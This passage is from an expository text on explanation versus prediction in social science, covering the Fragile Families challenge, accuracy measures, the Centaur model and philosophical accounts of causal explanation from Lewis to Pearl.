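
Watts replied that he accepted using empathy to think of explanations, but not to decide whether they are correct. Yamagishi's work fits this distinction, because the experiment decided whether the explanation was correct. Another of Turco and Zuckerman's examples is weaker, because they thought that imagining the people involved was enough to choose between two models. They applied Granovetter's model, in which a practice only gains appeal as others adopt it, to public goods, and Stanley Lieberson's, in which a practice loses appeal once it becomes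 too popular, to fashion. Watts pointed to mathematical work showing that both patterns can occur in either setting, depending on details that researchers would have to measure.

Watts also says that an explanation of a unique event cannot be causal, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the supposed causes. A historian might, for example, explain the Beatles' success by their musical background in Liverpool, a newly affluent generation of young Americans and the gloom after President Kennedy's assassination. Watts's rule seems too strong. Scriven's ink stain was a unique event too, and the person who knocked the table could explain it. But we have seen many things spill when someone knocked a table, and we have no comparable experience of national gloom and pop groups. His doubts about the Beatles explanation are therefore reasonable, even if his general rule is wrong.

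### The Fragile Families Challenge

Watts predicted that tests on new data would show that sociologists' explanations explain less than their papers suggest. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test, in which he later took part. The test used data from the Fragile Families study, which has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the children and their parents, carers and teachers, and had visited their homes. They had also collected data when the children were 15, but had not yet released it to outsiders.

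That delay made a contest possible. Participants received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine, along with six outcomes at age 15 for half the families, and had to predict those outcomes for the other half. The outcomes were the child's grades and grit, the household's material hardship, whether it had faced eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The organisers used some of the withheld families for a public leaderboard and the rest for the final scores. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

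The organisers scored each entry with a version of R² for withheld cases:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true outcome for family i, ŷᵢ is the prediction, and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. A perfect entry scores 1, and an entry that predicts the average for every family scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that the typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, is about 11 per cent smaller than it would be from guessing the average. With an R² of 0.05, it is less than 3 per cent smaller.

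Salganik and colleagues compared these entries with a simple regression on four variables that an expert had chosen. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome, or a closely related measure, when the child was nine. The best entries were only somewhat more accurate than this regression, and many were less accurate.

The teams used varied methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They mostly failed on the same families, such as those whose children had unusually high or low grades. Averaging the entries hardly helped. The poor results are therefore hard to blame on any one team's method. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that only 6 per cent of the training families had faced eviction, against 21 per cent with a layoff and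 23 per cent with job training, and that such differences make R² values hard to compare across outcomes.

### Why the grades were hard to predict

Several of the organisers then helped to interview 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024). The researchers deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below what the most accurate algorithm had predicted. The person leading each interview did not know the child's grades or the prediction.

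Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error much as the earlier decomposition did. They group bias and variance together as learning error, and they call the noise irreducible error, meaning the variation in outcomes among people whose records are identical. In the loan example, everyone with Ana's three figures gets a score of 20, though some of them would repay and others would not. No formula using only those figures can distinguish the two groups. The error is irreducible only relative to what someone has measured, so the term does not imply that the outcome was a matter of luck.

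The interviews suggested several sources of irreducible error. A girl whom the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but after the last childhood survey her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella dropped out of school. Charles, who attended an online school, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75 for a term when he was working in the basement, where he often played video games. Other relevant facts existed earlier, but the survey missed them. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because neighbours and relatives had kept her in school while her mother's life was chaotic. Hennessey had answered on the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but they fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out.

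Watts distrusts this kind of explanation. The researchers already knew how each child's grades had turned out when they analysed the interviews, and other children whose fathers died may have kept up their grades. Lundberg and colleagues say only that such events may have caused the difference. The interviews give good reason to think the survey missed things that matter, but they can't show how much of the error each missing factor accounts for.

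Learning error is easier to demonstrate. If an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed only linear effects and pairwise interactions, the model would still have 500,500 coefficients to estimate from 2,121 training cases. Adding variables may reduce irreducible error, but it can increase learning error unless the number of cases also grows.

A Dutch contest tested prediction with far more cases. According to the LISS Data Archive's *Predicting Fertility (PreFer) data challenge*, teams had to predict which people aged 18 to 45 in 2020 would have a child in the following three years. They could use data from a survey panel and from government registers, which cover the whole population. *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?* (Sivak and Stulp, 2026) reports that more than 150 people submitted over 70 models, and that accuracy was modest with both sources.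 Chance in conception and pregnancy limits how accurate predictions can be, but even the best models stayed below that limit. The survey gave slightly better predictions than the registers, although it covered far fewer people. Sivak and Stulp conclude that small samples are unlikely to be the main reason for poor prediction here.

Richer data may improve predictions of some outcomes. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) reports that language models could predict cognitive and educational outcomes from essays by people born in Britain in 1958, about as well as genetic data or expert assessment, or better. The researchers caution that this does not show what connects the essays with the outcomes.

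### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Whether a prediction counts as accurate depends partly on how researchers measure accuracy. In *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (2017), Hofman, Sharma and Watts took all the Twitter posts from February 2015 that linked to the 100 most popular websites and predicted how widely each would spread. They used one simple model, based on how well the same person's earlier posts had done. They then varied only the form of the question, the measure of accuracy and the threshold for leaving out unpopular posts or counting a post as a success, and they considered each choice defensible. Under one set of choices, a researcher could have called the predictions extremely accurate, while under another the model left 60 per cent of the variance unexplained.

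The favourable verdict was based on the AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose that nine posts get one share each and a tenth gets 1,000. A model that predicts one share for each of the nine and two for the tenth has a perfect AUC of 1, but its R² is below zero because it misses the tenth post by 998 shares. The AUC may be the right measure for an editor choosing which post to promote, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how many shares that post will get.

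Some researchers watch a post for a while before predicting how far it will spread. This improves the forecast, but it changes the question from why some posts succeed to which successful posts will keep spreading. Accuracy also means little without a baseline. Hofman and colleagues cite a study of 50,000 mobile phone users who were, in any given hour, at their most-visited location 70 per cent of the time. A model that predicts people's locations correctly 70 per cent of the time may therefore do no better than always guessing the most-visited one.

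Even with the right measure and a good baseline, a low score is ambiguous. Hofman and colleagues describe two imaginary worlds in which a few posts, books or songs succeed enormously and most do not. In "skill world", success depends almost entirely on some quality of the item, so anyone who could measure that quality could predict success almost perfectly. In "luck world", quality hardly matters and even a perfect model would predict poorly. Real outcomes lie between the two. If luck accounted for 70 per cent of the variance in an outcome, no model could score above 0.3 in the long run, and a model that scored 0.25 would have captured most of the predictable variance. Researchers usually do not know the highest score possible. The Dutch contest is unusual because biology gives an estimate of part of that limit.

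### What low accuracy says about a cause

Suppose the lender runs a randomised trial, waiving late fees for 10,000 borrowers and charging them as usual to another 10,000. In the first group 800 borrowers default, compared with 1,000 in the second. The difference is two percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.4, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Waiving the fees has prevented about a fifth of the defaults. Yet group membership accounts for only about 0.1 per cent of the variance in default, so it is almost useless for predicting whether an individual borrower will default.

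A low R² therefore doesn't refute the claim that a cause has an effect, even a large one by practical standards. Lundberg and colleagues similarly point out that researchers can estimate a group's average well even when its members differ greatly. A low R² does count against the stronger claim that the factors in a theory explain most of the differences in how people's lives turn out. Watts accepts that an R² of 0.10 can be useful, but objects when researchers leave it out and write as if they had explained the outcome.

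More than 750 published articles had used the Fragile Families data by the time of the contest, and Salganik and colleagues offer several ways to reconcile that research with the contest's results. If prediction is the measure of understanding, researchers may understand children's lives poorly. Or understanding may come from description and causal estimates, and prediction may be a bad measure of it. Existing knowledge may also be correct but incomplete, because it lacks a theory of why such outcomes are hard to predict. The contest alone can't show which explanation is right, and the answer may differ between articles. The results cast little doubt on an estimate of one policy's effect, but more on a claim to explain why some children fail at school.

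Failure to find an effect in new data damages a causal claim more than a low R² does. Jennie Brand and Yu Xie studied the earnings of college graduates in two surveys and reported that the people least likely to attend college gained the most from it. Watts notes that in a national survey the pattern was strong for men but almost absent for women, while in a Wisconsin survey the opposite was true. He praises them for using two surveys but thinks the evidence supports a weaker conclusion than theirs.

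### Combining explanation and prediction

In *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, Hofman, Watts and colleagues (2021) sort research into four kinds by how far it tries to estimate causal effects and how far it tests predictions of outcomes. The lender could do all four.

| | Little testing of predicted outcomes | Predicted outcomes tested |
|---|---|---|
| Not aimed at causal effects | Descriptive: compare default rates among borrowers with and without missed payments | Predictive: forecast which new applicants will default |
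| Aimed at causal effects | Explanatory: estimate how far waiving late fees reduces defaults | Integrative: predict the default rate after a fee waiver in another region, then check |

They want more of the last kind, which they call integrative modelling. It is a harder test of an explanation than the lender's trial, because the estimated effect has to hold in another setting and combine correctly with everything else that influences default there. The Computational Social Science Lab, which Watts directs, lists their practical proposals, including testing models in more than one domain, labelling each study by its type and level of detail, and registering predictive analyses in advance.

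Nate Breznau (2022), in *Integrating Computer Prediction Methods in Social Science*, broadly supports these guidelines but questions how well prediction serves the aims of most social scientists. He points out that the predictive methods came from computer science, where people have different goals and different ideas of what counts as knowledge. If the aim is to learn whether a policy had any effect at all, a good trial may be enough.

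*The Integration of Explanation and Prediction in Behavioral Science*, a 2026 review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, argues for combining explanation with prediction. Psychologists often study causes one at a time, so they establish that each has some effect without learning how much it matters or how it combines with others. For example, we know that German music affected sales in the wine shop, but not what would have happened if the shop had also been crowded and offering a discount. Predictive models capture how factors combine, but the patterns they find may not be causal and may not hold when conditions change. The review recommends experiments that vary many factors systematically, flexible models to fit the results, and tools for interpreting those models.

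### Using an accurate model to improve a theory

In 2020, Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths used an accurate but opaque model to find what a simple theory left out. They analysed a subset of the roughly 40 million decisions collected by the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot avoid killing someone. They began with a theory that each character has a value and people tend to save the side with the higher total.

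Researchers usually improve such a theory by looking at the cases where it fits the data worst. But when there are many different dilemmas, only a few people may have answered each one. If 25 people answer a dilemma on which opinion is evenly split, the share who choose one side will typically differ from 50% by about ten percentage points by chance alone. Many of the theory's worst apparent failures would then be noise.

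Agrawal and his colleagues instead trained a neural network on the decisions and compared the theory with the network's predictions. The network pools information across similar dilemmas, so its predictions are less noisy than the answers to any single dilemma. Where the network predicted well and the theory did not, the theory was probably missing a pattern. They added terms for these patterns and repeated the comparison. Among other things, people seemed to hold children less responsible than adults for crossing illegally, and gave human criminals less priority over animals than they gave other humans. The team then checked these effects independently.

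The network could not explain the choices by itself, but it showed where to look for an explanation and how much remained to be found. The website generated the dilemmas, so the people in the road did not depend on who was answering. This makes it easier to treat the patterns as causal than with survey data. The method can still miss anything that the network misses, and it is less useful where flexible models barely outperform simple ones. In the Fragile Families contest, for instance, the best entries predicted only slightly better than a model with four variables, so theorists could learn little from them about what to add.

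### The dispute over Centaur

In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a much more general model of this kind, in *Nature*. They took a large language model, a system trained to continue text, and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, containing more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than existing psychological models did. It also predicted choices well in some altered tasks, such as a familiar experiment with a new cover story.

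Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, but critics disputed this. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested its short-term memory and reported that it could repeat lists of up to 256 digits. Most people manage about seven, a limit that a theory of human memory ought to explain. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed or replaced the instructions for several tasks and found that Centaur could still predict the original participants' choices well. That suggests its predictions relied partly on regularities in the sequence of choices and didn't require understanding the task.

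Another group, including Sabrina Namazova and Sebastian Musslick, distinguished between predicting a person's next choice and simulating a whole experiment. To predict the next choice, Centaur uses the person's real choices so far. In a simulation, it continues from its own earlier choices, and the group found that its behaviour then differed systematically from people's. This resembles the difference between forecasting a Twitter post's reach after watching it spread for a while and forecasting it from the start.

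Centaur still predicts well despite these results, and Binz and colleagues also proposed a more modest use for it. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts of differing reliability. A language model produced a simple rule, that people pick the product with more positive ratings and consult the best expert only to break a tie. The researchers then applied Agrawal's method, with Centaur in place of the neural network. The rule failed when people followed a better expert against the majority, so the researchers changed it to weigh both considerations together. The revised rule fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. It is also a much better candidate for an explanation, because it identifies what people weigh and implies how their choices would change if the best expert favoured the other product.

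## Lewis's account: explaining as giving causal history

David Lewis argues in *Philosophical Papers Volume II* (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. Hempel had instead treated an explanation as an argument whose conclusion is that the event occurred. On Lewis's view, an explanation can be long or short, precise or vague, and need not mention a law.

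### The causes of a car crash

Lewis's example is a car crash. The road was icy, one tyre was bald, the driver was drunk, the corner was blind and another car was coming. The crash depended on each of these, because without any one of them it would not have happened, or would have been much less likely. Each also had its own causes, which were causes of the crash too, and this history may go back without end.

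These chains of causes branch as well as merge. The driver's recklessness, which went back to his childhood, led both to his drinking and to the bald tyre. There are also further causes between any two causes that someone mentions. The corner and the oncoming car made the driver swerve. The swerve, the ice and the tyre produced a skid, and the drunk driver braked, which made matters worse. Even this account leaves out most of what happened in the last second.

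People still talk about "the cause" of a crash. One person may say it was the tyre, another the drink, and a third the driver's bad upbringing. Lewis thinks all three are part of the crash's causal history, so these people don't disagree about what caused it. They differ about which part matters for their purposes, which might be the most surprising part, the easiest to put right or the one that deserves blame. The availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother are also causes, though they would hardly ever interest anyone.

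Lewis defines a causal history in terms of causal dependence. One event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without it, or would have been much less probable. The counterfactual must not reason backwards from an effect to its cause. We might say that if the barometer had not fallen, the air pressure must have been higher, and so there would have been no storm. That is backwards reasoning, so it does not make the storm depend on the barometer. The causal history of an event is then the smallest set that meets two conditions:

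1. It contains the event and all the events that are parts of it.
2. If it contains an event, it also contains everything on which that event depends.

A set that meets the second condition is closed under causal dependence. The condition works only backwards in time, from events to their causes, so the ice belongs to the history of this crash, but other accidents the ice caused that night do not.

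Because the second condition applies step by step, a causal history can include an event even if the outcome would have happened without it. Suppose a friend would have bought the driver whisky if the barman had refused to serve him, so the crash would have happened anyway. The barman's act is still one of the causes, because once he had served the driver and the friend had gone home, the driver's drunkenness depended on his emptying those glasses, and that depended on the barman's filling them.

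### Many kinds of causal information

The simplest way to give information about a causal history is to name one cause. An explainer can also list several causes that acted together, or trace a chain of them. But Lewis thinks people often explain things without identifying any particular cause. They may know only that the process was biological, or that it involved feedback, or that it resembled some more familiar process. On his reading, someone who says that we have lungs because they keep us alive means that lungs came from whatever process produces life-sustaining organs, which a believer in evolution and a believer in creation could both accept.

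Information about what a causal history leaves out also counts as explanatory. Suppose a head of state dies suddenly while a CIA agent is in the room, and someone asks why the agent was there. From the answer "Just coincidence", the questioner learns that there was no plot, even though the answer gives no cause of the agent's presence.

Lewis even defends a standard example of an empty explanation, in which a doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means a power to cause sleep. Lewis points out that the doctor still gives a little information, because he rules out another possible cause. The opium merchants might have known that opium does nothing, and secretly given a real sedative to everyone who took it. If the doctor is right, that is not what happened, and the sleep had something to do with the opium itself.

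Lewis's account also covers kinds of event. To explain why struck matches light is to describe what their causal histories have in common, such as friction, small hot spots and a compound that releases oxygen when heated. The histories need not match completely. Lewis suggests that historians and social scientists may have to settle for saying that events of some kind often come about in a certain way. Meteorologists do the same with storms, because the laws that cover a whole storm are too complicated to discover. A general account of how panics spread can therefore explain them without being a law, which avoids the difficulty that Hempel and Oppenheim met in the cotton panic, where nobody could state the laws.

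### Better and worse explanations

Lewis lists seven ways an attempt to explain can fall short. Suppose an employee of the lender tells Ana why it refused her application. What he says may be false. It may be true but say too little, or leave open possibilities that are too different from one another. He may have guessed correctly without good grounds. He may tell her only what she already knew. He may tell her about a part of the history that does not interest her. He may give her so much detail, or put it so badly, that she can't take it in or doesn't believe it. Finally, he may fail to correct a mistaken idea she started with, for instance that the lender refuses everyone on her street.

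None of these faults is specific to explanations. Lewis remarks that he could have made the same list for someone giving information about Melbourne's trains and trams.

Other philosophers also required a good explanation to show that the event was bound to happen, or was at least probable, or that it came about through familiar processes or simple laws. Lewis replies that an explanation should show these things only when they are true. Someone who suspects the CIA of being behind everything would be pleased to hear that it was behind the latest event, but their pleasure would not make a false explanation any better. Lewis responds similarly to the requirement that an explanation provide understanding. If understanding means seeing events as simple or familiar, providing it is no merit when the events are complicated and strange. If it means having information about an event's causes, every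 good explanation already provides it, so the requirement adds nothing.

Lewis's account supports Watts's complaint that sociologists accept explanations because they make sense. On this account, a false explanation is no better if it makes sense to its audience, although people may find it easier to take in. But Lewis offers no test for whether an explanation is true.

Lewis's main objection to the covering-law model is that it treats a complete derivation from laws as the ideal amount of information, so that anything less falls short. He accepts that such a derivation can explain an event when its premises describe causes, as they often do. Hempel had compared a causal statement that leaves the laws unstated to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere. Lewis replies that the treasure is more like a shipwreck's, scattered across the seabed. Nobody will ever find it all, but each coin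 is worth having and may help in finding the next. He concludes that explanation comes in larger and smaller amounts and has no natural unit.

The loan example supports Lewis. The derivation of Ana's refusal from the lender's formula is complete by Hempel's standard. But the causal history of the refusal also includes whatever led her to miss a payment, someone's decision to set the threshold at 40, and perhaps the past borrowers whose records produced the weight of −20. If Ana wants to know about any of these, the derivation doesn't help. On Lewis's account, Scriven's ink stain can also be explained without an unstated law, because anyone who knows that a knee knocked the table already knows part of the stain's causal history.

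Peter Railton, who defended covering laws, had already given up the idea of a standard unit of explanation. He imagined an enormous ideal text of linked derivations, and held that people explain an event by giving information about that text. Lewis thinks this leaves little to argue about except whether the laws are part of the explanation or only help people find the causes. He says they are not part of it, but doubts that anyone could settle the question, since in practice nobody learns about causes without learning something about laws.

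### Explanations that seem not to be causal

If all explanations of events give causal information, a single explanation that gives none would refute Lewis. He discusses three candidates.

In the first, a beam of light enters a block of uneven glass at A, passes through C and leaves at B. One might explain why it passes through C by Fermat's principle, which says that light takes the quickest path, since C lies on the quickest path from A to B. But the light does not plan its route, and the glass beyond C cannot cause it to reach C. Lewis is not sure that this explains anything. If it does, he says, it is because anyone who understands the principle already knows that the glass bends the beam at each point. Combined with that knowledge, the answer gives some indirect information about the glass between A and C, which is part of the causal history.

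The second case is a collapsing star that stops collapsing because it has reached the densest state that physics allows. In the example, nothing pushes back against the collapse. Lewis replies that this explanation too gives information about causes, because we learn from it that the stopping had none apart from the causes of the collapse itself.

The third case concerns Walt, who is immune to smallpox because he has antibodies. The antibodies don't cause his immunity, because his immunity consists in having them. Lewis agrees that this is a non-causal explanation, but denies that it explains an event. It explains the fact that something protects Walt, by identifying what does. His having the antibodies is an event, and explaining that event would mean saying how he came to have them.

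The reply about Walt is convincing, but the other two depend on a very broad idea of causal information. Bradford Skow's *Causal explanation* describes a harder case. Smith tries to share 23 strawberries equally among three children and fails, because 23 is not divisible by three. Her failure is an event, and the arithmetic seems to explain it, but the arithmetic isn't obviously information about causes.

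### Does the account let in too much?

Skow also sets out a precise version of Lewis's thesis. A complete hypothesis about an event lists its causes and adds that there were no others. A statement gives information about the causes if it is incompatible with at least one complete hypothesis. The doctor's remark about opium meets this standard because it rules out the hypothesis about the merchants.

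This definition also counts some statements as causal explanations that hardly seem to explain anything. Suppose someone breaks a window with a baseball bat. "The window broke because there are no ghosts" rules out every hypothesis on which a ghost helped to break it, so it qualifies. One could defend Lewis by saying that the statement is true but pointless, since everyone already knows there are no ghosts, and that we mistake its pointlessness for falsity. Skow doubts that we are confused in this way, and gives an example to which the defence does not apply. If radioactive decay has no cause, then "this atom decayed because its decay was uncaused" rules out every hypothesis on which it had one. The statement could be surprising news, but it sounds more like a reason to think that nothing explains the decay.

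Lewis could question the second example, because he holds that even chance events have causal histories. The atom could not have decayed if nothing had produced it. The ghosts are a more serious problem, and his reply about the star makes them harder to exclude, because in that reply he accepts the absence of a cause as an explanation. He says that not all causal information should be called "explanation", but he declines to say where to draw the line.

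A stricter theory would require an explanation to identify at least one cause. That would exclude the ghosts, but also the answer "just coincidence", which does seem to explain something. It would still allow the birth of the driver's grandmother, which was a cause of the crash. Her birth is a poor explanation because it would also have been part of the driver's history if he had got home safely.

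### Fact and foil

Someone who asks why a thing happened often wants to know why it happened rather than something else. In the question "why P rather than Q?", P is the fact, which occurred, and Q is the foil, which did not. The answer depends on the foil. Khalifa points out that explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry is very different from explaining why she did well in chemistry rather than biology. The first answer might mention that she worked harder than John, and the second that she had a better teacher for chemistry.

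Lewis illustrates his own account of contrast with a visit he made to Melbourne in 1979. He went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. It would be wrong to explain this contrast by saying that he liked places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains. That liking was one cause of his visit, but it would also have been a cause if he had gone to one of the other places. To answer a contrastive question, we cite part of the actual causal history that would not have been part of the foil's history, had the foil happened instead.

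Peter Lipton credits Lewis with recognising that a cause can explain a fact relative to one foil but not another. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he runs especially well. The altitude may explain why he won rather than Christie, who has no such advantage. It won't explain why he won rather than Williams, who also runs especially well there, because it would have helped Williams to win too.

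But Lewis's condition is too weak. Suppose, in the Melbourne example, that Oxford had invited him too. Monash's invitation would still meet the condition, because it was a cause of his visit to Melbourne and would not have been a cause of a visit to Oxford. Yet it would no longer explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford.

In 1990 Lipton proposed the Difference Condition. To explain why P rather than Q, one must name a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. An event corresponds to the cause if it would have been related to Q as the cause was related to P. An invitation from Oxford would correspond to the one from Monash, so the Monash invitation works as an explanation only if Oxford sent none. The explainer therefore doesn't need to know all the causes of P, only one that makes the difference.

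The condition works well for comparisons between loan applicants. If someone asks why the lender refused Ana rather than Ben, the answer is her missed payment, since their income and savings are the same. Another applicant has the same savings as Ana and has also missed one payment, but earns £50,000. That applicant scores 50 + 10 − 20 = 40, so the model approves the application. The missed payment can't explain why the lender refused Ana rather than this applicant, since both missed one, so the answer is Ana's lower income.

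The answer is less clear when the foil is a different outcome for the same person. If Ana asks why the lender refused her rather than approving her, there is no second applicant to compare her with. On Lewis's version, she has to imagine the history her approval would have had, but her question does not specify which history to imagine. If she would have been approved because she had made the missed payment, that history would still include her income of £30,000, so her income is not the answer. If she would have been approved because she earned £50,000, her lower income is part of the answer.

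The idea of a foil also helps Lewis account for chance events. We often explain such events, yet it seems that if something happened by chance, there is no reason why it happened rather than not. Lewis accepts both claims. A chance event has causes, and citing them explains why it happened. But if the same causes could have led to another outcome, that outcome would have had the same causal history, so nothing can explain why one happened rather than the other, even if one was much more probable.

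Paresis fits this account if chance alone determines which patients with untreated syphilis develop it. The infection can then explain why a particular man has paresis, even though it did not make the disease probable. It cannot explain why he developed it and another untreated patient did not. Similarly, the lender's records cannot explain why one borrower with Ana's figures defaulted and another did not. But the borrowers may have differed in something the lender never measured, such as a sudden illness, in which case an explanation exists that the lender does not have.

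### Van Fraassen on relevance

Bas van Fraassen, who told the story of the tower built to cast a shadow, thinks explanation depends on context more deeply than this. He defines a why-question by the fact P, a contrast class X containing P and its foils, and a relevance relation R, which determines what sort of answer counts. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It means that P is true, the other members of X are false, A is true, and A is relevant in the sense of R.

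Changing the contrast class can remove an explanation. A mother who asks why her eldest son has paresis and her other sons do not can learn that he had untreated syphilis. But there is no answer to why he has it and the other members of his country club do not, if they all had untreated syphilis too.

The relevance relation can change while the fact and its foils stay the same. A father asks his son why the porch light is on, and the son says that the switch is closed and current is reaching the bulb. This sounds impudent, because the father probably wanted to hear that they were expecting visitors. The same answer would be good if they were rewiring the house and the father feared a short circuit.

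Lewis would say that the father wants to know about different parts of one causal history. Van Fraassen thinks this is incomplete, and borrows an example from Norwood Russell Hanson. After a fatal road accident, a doctor blames bleeding, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder faulty brakes and a town planner tall shrubs at the corner. The planner takes the brakes as given and says that without the shrubs the accident need not have happened. The carriage-builder takes the shrubs as given and considers better brakes. Van Fraassen argues that nobody can do both at once, so the answers do not simply add up. He also denies that an all-knowing being would have a complete explanation. It would have the information to answer any question, but that information would explain nothing until someone asked a particular one.

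Lewis's standard for a good answer is looser than Hempel's. The answer should favour the fact over its foils, even if it makes the fact less probable. In his numerical example, ten outcomes start with a probability of 0.099 each, and another 990 share the small remainder. The answer lowers the first outcome to 0.090 but lowers each of its nine close rivals to about 0.001. The first outcome is now less likely than before, but far more likely than any other.

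Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen leaves relevance unanalysed, although the main purpose of a theory of explanation is to say what makes an answer relevant. If R could be any relation, someone interested in astrology could make the position of the planets an answer to any question. Van Fraassen does say that a factor can be relevant to an explanation only if it is relevant to the event according to accepted science. But then the context only selects from those factors, which is close to Lewis's position. Hanson's example doesn't clearly separate the two positions either. The planner and the carriage-builder consider different changes, but both are right about what caused the accident, and a road-safety inquiry could use both answers.

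### The communication-first account

If interests only select among causes, we should be able to say how. Michael Strevens compared the philosopher who discusses how scientists communicate to an astronomer who studies atmospheric distortion only to see the stars more clearly. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) reply that communication accounts for much of what philosophers have said about explanation. They still hold that "P because A" is true only if A was a cause of P, so explanation is more than communication. But they derive everything else that makes an explanation good from a general theory of how people choose what to say and interpret what others say.

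The theory has three stages. It begins with a listener who considers several causal situations possible, gives each a probability, and has a decision to make. A literal-minded listener who hears an explanation rules out the situations in which it is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest. A speaker anticipates this and chooses the statement that will most help the listener to decide well, minus any cost of saying or understanding it. A more sophisticated listener then asks why the speaker chose that statement and not another. The value of the explanation is:

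goodness = listener's expected reward after hearing it − expected reward without it

In one example, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross with him. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but wonders whether Charlie is also cross because Bob forgot his birthday. He asks Alice. If lateness is the only cause, Bob should apologise for that alone; otherwise, he should apologise for both. The right apology is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Bob thinks the two situations equally likely, so without help his expected reward is 0.

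Alice says, "because you were late". Bob already knew that his lateness was a cause, so taken literally, this tells him nothing new. But Alice would have mentioned the birthday if it had also been a cause, because that would have been more helpful. Bob therefore infers that lateness was the only cause and makes the right apology, so the explanation is worth 1 − 0 = 1. Lewis listed stale news as a fault, but this example fits his account if the information an explanation gives includes what Bob can infer from Alice's choice of words.

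Harding and colleagues also offer a simpler reading of Hanson's accident, in which all four speakers describe parts of the same causal structure and each chooses the part their audience can use. We assume that the doctor is writing a report on the death and that the carriage-builder is talking to engineers. If the doctor had seen the accident and had to testify about whether the driver was paying attention, describing the victim's injuries would be unhelpful, because the audience's needs would matter more than the doctor's profession.

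This account fills in what Lewis left to the ordinary standards of giving information, but it is stricter about what counts as an explanation. Since "because" has to introduce a cause, the account excludes the ghosts, and it also seems to exclude his explanation of why the star stopped collapsing. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are artificially simple. They also assume that the listener already knows which factors might be involved and is unsure only about their values and how they are connected. But explanations are often most useful when they introduce a factor the listener had not thought of. Ana, for instance, may not know that the lender looks at missed payments, and the model does not yet cover explanations that would give her this information.

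## Interventions, counterfactuals and formal causal models

Lewis defined causal dependence through counterfactuals, so to apply his account we have to imagine that the cause had not occurred and judge what would have followed. Later accounts replace some of that judgement with calculation from a causal model, which someone still has to supply.

### Explanation as a guide to change

The philosopher James Woodward (1997) holds that an explanation identifies a pattern of counterfactual dependence. It shows how the outcome would change if the factors it cites were different, so the relationship it describes should still hold under interventions. Woodward (2000) requires only that the explanation correctly describe what would happen if someone carried out these interventions, even if nobody can. For example, we cannot move the moon closer, but Newton's explanation of the tides implies that doing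 so would make them higher.

Interventions settle the direction of explanation in the flagpole example. Sawing a metre off the pole shortens its shadow, but shining a lamp on the shadow's tip shortens the shadow without shortening the pole.

Lewis also got the direction right, by ruling out backwards reasoning, but Woodward requires more information from an explanation. Lewis could count "just coincidence" as an explanation of the CIA agent's presence because it rules out a plot. But it gives no information about what would have kept the agent away, so it seems to fall short of Woodward's standard. Ana's missed payment meets the standard when we cite it along with the formula, because we can then work out that her score of 20 would have been 40 with no missed payments and 0 with two.

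Woodward also requires the relationship to be invariant, meaning that it stays the same while various other things change. A relationship can be invariant within limits and have exceptions outside them, so it need not be a law of nature, whereas Hempel required an explanation to include a law. If waiving late fees reduces defaults among one lender's borrowers in good years and bad, that can explain a fall in defaults there even if the same policy fails elsewhere.

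The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses the charge that interventionist theories are circular. An intervention is itself a cause, so someone who lacked the idea of causation couldn't learn it from the theory. That matters to a philosopher who wants to define causation in other terms, but not much to a lender who wants to know what a fee waiver would do. Interventionists also don't have to agree with Lewis that every explanation of an event is causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes that they can accept non-causal explanations, though the version it describes doesn't try to cover them and so would leave out Smith's 23 strawberries.

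### Structural causal models

The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned interventions into an operation on equations. A structural causal model contains exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that fixes its value from the values of others. A context is a full list of values for the exogenous variables. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, which appeared in 2005, mostly consider models without feedback, where each context gives exactly one solution. For the lender, with u₁, u₂ and u₃ as the exogenous variables, the model is:

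I := u₁, S := u₂, M := u₃
Score := 10I + 5S − 20M
Approve := 1 if Score ≥ 40, otherwise 0

The sign := means that the left side gets its value from the right side, not the other way round. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. If a clerk overwrites Ana's score with 40, the lender approves her application, but M is still 1. If we treated the formula as ordinary algebra, we could rearrange it and wrongly conclude that she had missed no payments.

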